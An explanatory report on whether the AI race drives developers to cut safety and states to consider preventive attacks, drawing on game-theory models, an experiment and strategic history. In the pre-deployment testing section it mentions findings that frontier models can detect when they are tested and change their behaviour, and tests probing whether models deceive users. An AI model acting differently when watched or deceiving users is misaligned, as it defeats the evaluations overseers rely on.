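# Safety corner-cutting and preventive action in the AI race: what the evidence shows

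## What are the two explanations, and what would a test of them involve?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have competed to build more capable artificial intelligence. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or outdo people at most mental work. Some researchers expect superintelligence, AI far beyond any human mind, to follow soon after. Executives and politicians often call the contest a race, and researchers who think the race is dangerous give two reasons.

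The corner-cutting explanation is that rivals spend too little on safety because each gains from speed while the harm falls on everyone. The preventive explanation is that a state acts against a rival now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot trust promises about how the rival will use its strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat both as real dangers of a contest between the United States and China. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Common safety rules would address corner-cutting but would do little to reassure a government that fears its rival's strength. That government may fear a rival with reliable, obedient AI more than one with faulty AI.

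### The corner-cutting explanation

Overfishing is a familiar parallel. A skipper who takes one more load keeps all the profit, while every skipper shares the loss of breeding stock. A skipper who holds back alone gives up income and saves few fish, because others catch them. According to the MSC (2026), a body that certifies fisheries, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now classes 62.4% of fish stocks as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5% two years earlier, though the newer survey covers more stocks and uses a new method. Well-managed fisheries tend to have healthy stocks, which suggests that weak rules are more of a problem than fishing itself. UN News' *Global fish production hits new high, but climate threats loom* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the FAO calls on governments to end harmful subsidies and combat illegal fishing.

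A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, may win customers and investment by releasing a month early. If its haste helps someone make a biological weapon or lets a system escape human control, the damage spreads far beyond the developer and its customers. Economists call this free-riding: enjoying a shared benefit, here lower catastrophic risk, while leaving others to provide it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers will cut corners to gain an advantage because AI is hard to make safe and there are benefits to being first.

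The parallel is imperfect because a faulty product also hurts its maker, through lost customers and lawsuits, so a developer has selfish reasons to fix everyday failures. Free-riding should therefore be most visible in work to prevent rare harms too large for any company to pay for. Also, unlike fish, catastrophes that have not happened can't be counted, so the evidence has to come from what developers put into safety, such as weeks of testing, staff and computing power.

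### The preventive explanation

Germany before the First World War is the usual historical case of a power that feared a rival's growth. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, writes that by 1910 the General Staff, which drew up the army's war plans, had come to see Russia's arms build-up as particularly threatening. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the General Staff's chief, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, urged the Foreign Ministry to seize any opportunity to start a war if Germany wanted a chance of winning it. How far such fear explains the outbreak of war is disputed. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disagrees that Germany acted in 1914 because it was falling behind in an arms race, and points instead to the great powers' strategies.

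German generals had wanted a preventive war long before 1914. Stein notes that Moltke's uncle asked Chancellor Bismarck for one in 1875 and again in 1887, and that Alfred von Schlieffen asked for one in 1905. Political leaders refused each time, and Schlieffen probably lost his post because of his request. This history is a caution for anyone looking at AI, because a motive for attack can persist for decades without leading to one, and a general's memorandum is poor evidence of what a government will do.

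In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon examines why wars recur even though they are costly and both sides could strike a deal. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side fears that the other will later have the power and the motive to break it. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war.

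The AI version depends on the possibility of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A country about to gain such a lead can promise not to abuse it, but once it has the lead, nobody can punish it for breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. It concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, and much easier if they remained unsure. So the preventive motive depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Fearon doubts that they would be right, arguing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

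The country that is ahead could also attack, because it fears losing its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

Preventive action responds to a feared future shift in power, while pre-emptive action responds to an attack thought to be imminent. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, when an Egyptian attack seemed close. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive because it was meant to stop a future nuclear threat. The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal while preventive war usually is not. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer the word "pre-emptive",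 as the Bush administration did for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Much writing on AI also uses that word. Brundage, for example, calls military action to keep another state from acquiring threatening AI "preemptive war", though it is prevention in the older, stricter sense.

### The actors and their tools

The American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. In China the leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. All of them need large numbers of specialised chips. The supply chain for most of the advanced ones runs through the American designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

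The two states that matter most, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, but they may want different things. Mueller points out that Beijing might be content to let American firms reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use, which would give it more interest in spying than in sabotage. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, American fear of a Chinese sprint would be mistaken, but it could still drive American conduct.

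Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before its release. For example, company staff, and sometimes outsiders, try to get the model to deceive its users or to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer usually summarises the results in a "system card" published with the model. Tests can reveal a danger, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Testers may run out of time, and Rendall and colleagues cite findings that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

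A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and specifies stronger safeguards for each. The company writes the policy and can revise it.

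An export control is a law requiring a government licence, which may carry conditions, to send listed goods or technology abroad. The United States has used such controls to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips, and has loosened them at times. Limiting supply in this way is a form of denial, which means keeping a rival from inputs it needs without attacking it. Mueller's definition of preventive attack covers armed force and related means such as cyberattacks, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. By that definition, a chip ban would not be a preventive attack, though its motive might still be preventive.

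### Four combinations to look for

Both companies and states can neglect safety or try to hold rivals back, so the type of actor does not determine which mechanism is at work, even though writers usually illustrate corner-cutting with companies and preventive action with states.

| | Giving up safety for speed | Holding a rival back |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | Shorter tests, weaker safety frameworks, hurried releases | Lobbying for limits on rivals, refusing them access to models, sabotage |
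| **States** | Blocking or repealing safety rules to keep a lead | Export controls, covert sabotage, military strikes |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formally models states in the lower left-hand box, where two rival countries each cut safety to the bare minimum. There are signs of the same thinking in practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's argument in Paris that, in a world of weaponised AI, only American leadership in AI can "safeguard American AI". It also describes a submission in which Google told the government that national security requires a "pro-innovation approach", which the paper interprets as code for minimal regulation. The two rows of the table are therefore connected, because a company can ask its government to regulate safety lightly and cite a foreign rival as the reason.

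Firms that hold rivals back get less attention. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI companies might attack their commercial competitors. But companies have always tried to keep competitors down for profit, so such conduct supports the preventive explanation only if the company acts out of fear of what the rival will later be strong enough to do.

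The fear that drives preventive action can also lead officials to skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Officials who did so would hardly be free-riding, because they would knowingly expose their own country to the danger.

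A test therefore has to cover patterns of behaviour as well as single acts. If the corner-cutting explanation is right, we should expect safety work to shrink when rivals draw close, and developers to accept burdens if a rule binds everyone but refuse to take them on alone. If the preventive explanation is right, we should expect governments to target what the rival needs to grow, act when they expect the balance to shift, and keep going whatever the rival promises. Talk of winning the race fits both explanations equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Some conduct may fit neither. For example, safety tests may get shorter because the tools have improved, and a government may repeal safety rules because it dislikes regulation in general.

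### How far to trust the evidence

Company documents are the best record of what a developer promised and when, since anyone can compare one version of a safety framework with the next. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a test to beat a competitor, and a system card covers only what the developer chose to disclose. Leaked messages and the accounts of former staff can show what people argued about in private, but leakers choose which documents to release, and former employees may have a grievance or shares in a rival. Outside testers know firsthand how long they had with a model, but they depend on the developer for future access, so their complaints deserve more weight than their praise.

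Laws and licensing rules show exactly what a government did and when, but their stated purpose may not be the real one, and they may go unenforced. Speeches are weaker evidence because they are easier to make. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A speech is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a company asks for a rule that would slow its own work.

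Of these sources, only experiments let a researcher change the competitive pressure and observe the effects. However, the players are usually volunteers or AI models playing for small stakes, so the results can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it influenced a board of directors or a president.

The lack of publicly known attacks is the hardest evidence to interpret. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues point out that a large missile strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination could stay hidden, so this lack doesn't prove that there have been none. Even a true absence of attacks would prove little so soon. Burdette and Demelash take the preventive motive seriously but still put the probability of war low in absolute terms, so four quiet years were likely whether or not the preventive explanation is correct.

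## How does competition lead developers to cut safety?

Game theorists have built several models in which developers cut safety even though they would all prefer a race in which everyone was careful. The models differ on when this happens and whether trust alone could stop it, so they lead to different expectations of how real companies will behave.

### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers the disaster.

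A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

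When µ (how much skill matters relative to haste) and e (how much each team minds losing) both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If e is halved for the two teams, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because a team then gains little by cutting safety.

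If every team can see how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader is therefore less careful when a rival is close behind. In the two-team example, knowing each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from a half to two thirds.

Each team in this model chooses once and cannot watch, bargain with or punish the others. The model also assumes that precautions slow development, so it is not evidence that they do. A developer has no reason to drop a precaution that makes a product more reliable without slowing development.

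### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

A game with only two choices makes it easier to study whether developers could keep a promise to be careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. The same reasoning applies to two companies. Whoever reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other side receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to be first. Acceleration by either side reduces both sides' payoffs by c when AGI arrives, whoever wins.

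The example below is a simplification of the RAND model. A lone accelerator wins with chance p, and harm D falls on both sides only if the winner accelerated. When both sides are cautious, each can expect (A + B)/2. A side that breaks away raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to p, which is worth (p − 0.5)(A − B), but it also exposes itself to an expected harm of pD. Leaving mutual caution therefore pays when:

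(p − 0.5)(A − B) > pD

If A is 10, B is 0 and p is 0.8, the extra chance of winning is worth 3. Breaking away is then worthwhile if D is 3, because the expected harm is 2.4, but not if D is 5, because the expected harm rises to 4. The table gives one side's expected payoff in each situation.

| Harm and own choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **D = 3**, stay cautious | 5 | −0.4 |
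| **D = 3**, accelerate | 5.6 | 2 |
| **D = 5**, stay cautious | 5 | −2 |
| **D = 5**, accelerate | 4 | 0 |

With D at 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 2 each instead of the 5 each they would get if both were cautious. Trust doesn't help, because even a side that was certain its rival would be cautious would gain by accelerating.

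With D at 5, this is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching its rival, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration can both last. Mutual caution depends on fairly strong trust. On these numbers, a side should stay cautious only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With D at 4, just past the tipping point, it would need to be more than 90% sure. With D at 10, a chance above one in six would be enough.

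The RAND model has a slightly different threshold. In that model, a developer that accelerates alone is certain to suffer the harm, so with the same numbers any c above 3 removes the incentive to do so, whereas the simplified version needs a D above 3.75. Once a rival has accelerated in the RAND model, the harm will happen anyway, so a developer always does better by accelerating too.

In either version, the harm that matters is the harm the decision-maker counts. A catastrophe might harm the public far more than any company, but a company that considers only its own lost profits may still put D at 3. Free-riding thus pushes developers towards the prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, we should expect developers to break voluntary promises even while their rivals keep theirs, and only penalties for breaking the rules would change much. In an assurance game, developers should be willing to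 hold back once they can check that others are doing so. Restraint would then break down because developers suspected each other, or because one of them really was reckless.

Public statements are a poor way to tell these situations apart. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", as a sign that firms would like to slow down if their rivals did the same. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answer, because in both games developers do better if they are all cautious than if they all rush. A developer's behavior when its rivals are visibly holding back would be more revealing.

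*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, argues that the risk of extinction is enough to create an assurance game. Suppose everyone gets zero if nobody builds superintelligence, while a lone builder gains W if it keeps control and loses L if the AI kills everyone. Building alone is a bad bet once the probability of extinction exceeds W/(W + L). This threshold is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both put the risk at 10% or more.

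A commenter on the essay pointed out that W could be enormous for a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing. The argument also depends on comparing a race with a world where nobody builds the technology. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive regardless of what the players do, so a side that holds back alone mostly raises its own chance of coming second.

In another version of the RAND game, both sides choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn income from ordinary AI products in the meantime. If they value the lead more than they fear the harm, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI looks closer, because the prize then outweighs the income from waiting. If they fear the harm more, restraint becomes easier to sustain. A threat to accelerate permanently after any breach can also keep both sides cautious, if each can detect a breach. *Equilibrium Strategies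 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, and finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

### Seeing a rival slow down

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that push their technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Every step raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues once the next step's risk of disaster matches or exceeds its proportional gain in profit. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster, and they certainly will if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop.

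Faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, it can tempt a firm to let its rival stop first, because the firm won't have to wait as long for confirmation. They are still more favourable to openness than Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually made the race more dangerous. The results differ because the firms learn different things and can respond in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team must choose once, so it has reason to hurry if it discovers that a rival is close, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see its rival stop, which gives it reason to stop as well.

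*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer in their interest, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until its rival or the research catches up. When the danger is moderate, either pattern can last.

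Faster safety research favours restraint in this model, but a race is still possible even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the wider losses would make restraint easier to sustain.

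### More rivals and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the industry's resources, more of the total goes to speed and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

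In the same model, firms have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe, spends billions on AI and calls for rules that bind everyone may therefore be consistent.

The number of competitors doesn't reliably predict the danger, though. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger requires at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. A test of the corner-cutting explanation should therefore give more weight to how close rivals are than to their number.

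Free-riding and competition for a prize are separate pressures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each contributes in an illustrative scenario where three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The scenario runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, the transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

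Gan traces the difference to how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over time, before a developer will accept it. Under the common limit, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing developer requires about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 reflects impatience and 0.005 reflects free-riding, since each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

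The two pressures also reinforce each other. With free-riding but no contest, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If each developer counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Gan attributes 65% of the gap between racing and coordination to the contest, averaging over the order in which the two pressures are removed. That share drops to 44% if the baseline chance of catastrophe under racing is 25%.

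These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore isn't evidence that developers are racing.

Gan's main scenario shows how a developer can cut safety without cutting its safety budget. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, but racing leaves less time for that research to produce results. If a rule raised the share to 25%, racing developers would put 75% into capability research, up from 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits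 that six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on how fast developers move.

Gan's findings differ from those of Bueno de Mesquita's group on how much one cautious company can achieve. According to UChicago News, the group's model implies that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully. In Gan's scenario, when one developer nearly stops capability research, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common limit would achieve. Under other assumptions about the prize, rivals speed up when one developer cuts back slightly.

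Competition can make companies release AI products too early, but it can also make them wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately first. An early release wins customers, but it also shows whether the product is safe. Because AI systems have much in common, the rival learns something about its own product without having to release it. If being first is valuable enough, both firms may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to do so. If the product is riskier and private tests reveal little, each may delay its release to free-ride on what the other's release reveals, so a slow launch is not always a sign of extra care.

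### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

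The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

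Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

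The researchers added the 10% group after players behaved differently than their original model predicted. Unsafe play in this group differed significantly from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, Unsafe play was more common at the higher risks, but the test statistics and regression estimates indicate that it was less common.

The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers had not committed to these tests in advance. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player in an average position who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose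 Unsafe more, and those who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is fragile. In the most detailed regressions, the effect applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for the player's opening move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The evidence that players respond to a rival's choice is stronger, but it also weakens in the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that regression, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

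The experiment also did not test a central part of the corner-cutting explanation, that developers can pass danger on to others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every player faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so there was no group without competition for comparison. Two players who chose Unsafe also earned more per round than two who chose Safe, so Unsafe would have been tempting even without a rival. The results suggest that people may match a competitor's risk-taking even when they bear the danger themselves. Shared harm could strengthen that tendency, because players would ignore the harm to the other player, or weaken it by giving both a reason to hold back.

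### What the corner-cutting explanation predicts

If competition leads frontier developers to cut safety, the effects should appear in testing times, release dates and written safety policies. The models and the experiment suggest several patterns to look for:

- Safety work that shrinks as a rival draws level should recover when a developer has a comfortable lead. If a developer with a long lead cuts just as much, competition is probably not the reason.
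- Developers should hurry or relax their rules soon after a rival does so. Similar changes at times when no rival has moved would count against the explanation.
- Cuts should fall most heavily on precautions against rare disasters that would harm everyone.
- Developers should prefer common limits to limits they bear alone, so their own promises should include exceptions for what rivals do.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer will speed up even when it can see that its rivals are holding back. In an assurance game, restraint should last while rivals can check on each other and fail when they lose confidence.
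- Restraint should be weaker where companies can keep their most capable models secret for longer.
- If developers value the lead more than they fear the harm, they should cut more as they come to believe that AGI is near.
- Rules that require more safety work but leave speed alone should lead developers to put more effort into capability research, which would cancel part of the benefit.

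## How could fear of a rival's rise lead a state to strike, and what would that look like?

Unlike a developer that saves time and money by cutting corners, a state that attacks a rival usually loses lives and wealth even if it wins. The preventive explanation therefore has to show why the state's leaders would not settle for a bargain instead.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

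Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, so each can expect 0.4 from a war. If B hands over 0.4, A gains nothing by fighting, and B keeps 0.6. That is 0.2 more than B could expect from a war, and equals the value the war would have destroyed. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that in this simple game B always does better to concede what A could expect from a war than to fight, however much that is, as long as fighting destroys some of the territory's value and both sides know the odds.

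Fearon offers two main reasons why states fight anyway. First, states know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do and have reason to exaggerate both, so a state may offer its rival too little. AI programmes add to this uncertainty because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. The second reason is the commitment problem, which Powell argues can explain wars that uncertainty cannot.

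In Powell's example, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions it hoped would satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that no concession it could accept would be enough. It therefore went to war knowing more about its enemy than when it was making concessions. More openness about AI programmes might clear up misunderstandings, but it could also confirm a government's fears.

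In a commitment problem, two states may fight even when both have complete information. If state A is stronger today but state B is about to overtake it, B must promise A a generous share of future benefits to keep the peace, because A could win most of them by fighting now. Once B is stronger, it will be tempted to take that share back. Powell explains that B is certain to want to break its promise if the shift in power is large and fast enough. A foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. A slow shift is less dangerous because B can compensate A for each small loss of strength as it happens.

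Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A state that gives way makes its rival stronger and invites further demands. Giving way over advanced chips could have the same effect, since they help a country build the AI that would strengthen its bargaining position later.

He also describes a route to war that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival means paying for weapons year after year, and a government may decide that one war would cost less. An AI race that required ever more spending could create that motive even if neither side expected to fall behind.

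### A worked example

A simplified example shows how large a shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and each values next period's benefit at 0.9 times this period's, so the whole benefit over time is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war reduces the declining state's payoff by c and gives the winner the entire benefit permanently. The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights now and p2 if it fights later.

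If it fights now, it can expect 10p1 − c. If it waits, the most it can get this period is 1, when the rising state concedes everything to avoid a war. From the next period on, the rising state needs to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 10p2 − c. The declining state therefore fights now if:

10p1 − c > 1 + 0.9(10p2 − c)

Rearranging gives:

(p1 − 0.9p2)/0.1 > 1 + 0.1c

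The left-hand side measures how much better the state's odds of winning a war are now than later. The right-hand side is the largest payment the rival can make this period, plus the saving from delaying the cost of war by one period.

| Situation | p1 | p2 | c | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.1 | 1.2 | Fights |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.2 | Does not fight |
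| Large shift, nuclear-scale cost | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 4.1 | 5 | Does not fight |

These results depend on what the rival could take after the shift. In the first situation, a later war would be worth −1 to the declining state, and in the formula the rival can push the state down to that level by demanding more than the disputed benefit. The state would therefore fight now at any cost below 31, about three times the value of the benefit. If the rival could take only the benefit, the state would fight only at a cost below 4. A government that fears for its country's survival will therefore accept a far costlier war than one that fears losing a share of world markets.

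Under the formula, a change in beliefs can also be enough to make a state fight. Suppose the declining state sees a one-in-ten chance that its odds will fall to 0.1, and otherwise expects them to stay at 0.5. Its expected p2 is 0.46 and the left side of the formula is 0.86, so with c at 2 it waits. If it puts the chance at one in three, the left side rises to 1.7 and it fights.

The example also assumes that a successful attack settles the matter permanently, but a raid on a laboratory or data centre might only delay the rival. Suppose the declining state gets the whole benefit until the rival recovers, and nothing afterwards. With even odds of success and a cost of 2, the attack is worthwhile only if the delay lasts at least nine periods. If each period is a year, few raids would delay a rival long enough.

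Several other simplifications make war more likely in the example than in reality. The shift happens all at once, and the rising state always exploits its new strength. The rising state also cannot give up more than one period's benefit in advance or slow its own rise. If it could slow its rise, the two states might agree to replace one large shift with a series of small ones, which the second row of the table suggests need not lead to war.

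Such an agreement on AI would be hard to verify. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that AI's military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often work the same way. Inspectors would therefore need access to a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would grant to a rival.

### Why reassurance is difficult

If a rising state cannot slow down, it could try to convince its rival that it won't abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons the rival might doubt such a promise. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, so an aggressive government could behave well until it has the advantage and then break its word. Governments also change, and leaders who don't want to dominate others may start to want to as domination becomes possible.

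A public promise may not constrain a president, even if breaking it would damage the country's reputation, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gains from it. The paper therefore also considers measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its AI to threaten another country's survival, though it describes the strongest as speculative.

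However, an adversary that is unsure of America's lead or intentions needs less reassurance. If it also expects to catch up, it needs to believe in American restraint only while the lead lasts.

Companies can cause this kind of fear without any government directing them. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A commercial race between American developers could therefore alarm Beijing, even if each company cared only about beating the others.

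### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, a well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack. They argue that a country could race without a significant risk of war only if the rival didn't grasp the technology's importance, the project stayed secret, or the rival still believed it could win.

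A full-scale war with a nuclear power could be as disastrous for the attacker as losing the race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the attacker might expect to keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. In the worked example, such an attacker would believe that c is closer to 2 than to 40. If it were wrong, it could start a full-scale war.

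The argument also depends on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts it because an attacker would have to destroy a nuclear power's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A country with secure nuclear forces could still threaten terrible damage after losing its lead in AI. Nuclear weapons thus discourage preventive war by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker and decline less frightening.

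Burdette and Demelash set out a more general framework, with four variables that determine the pressure to attack:

- **The expected shift in power**, including its size, speed and permanence.
- **The effectiveness of an attack** in preventing that shift.
- **The cost of an attack**, including retaliation and escalation.
- **How inevitable conflict seems**, whether as a war or as extreme demands from a stronger rival.

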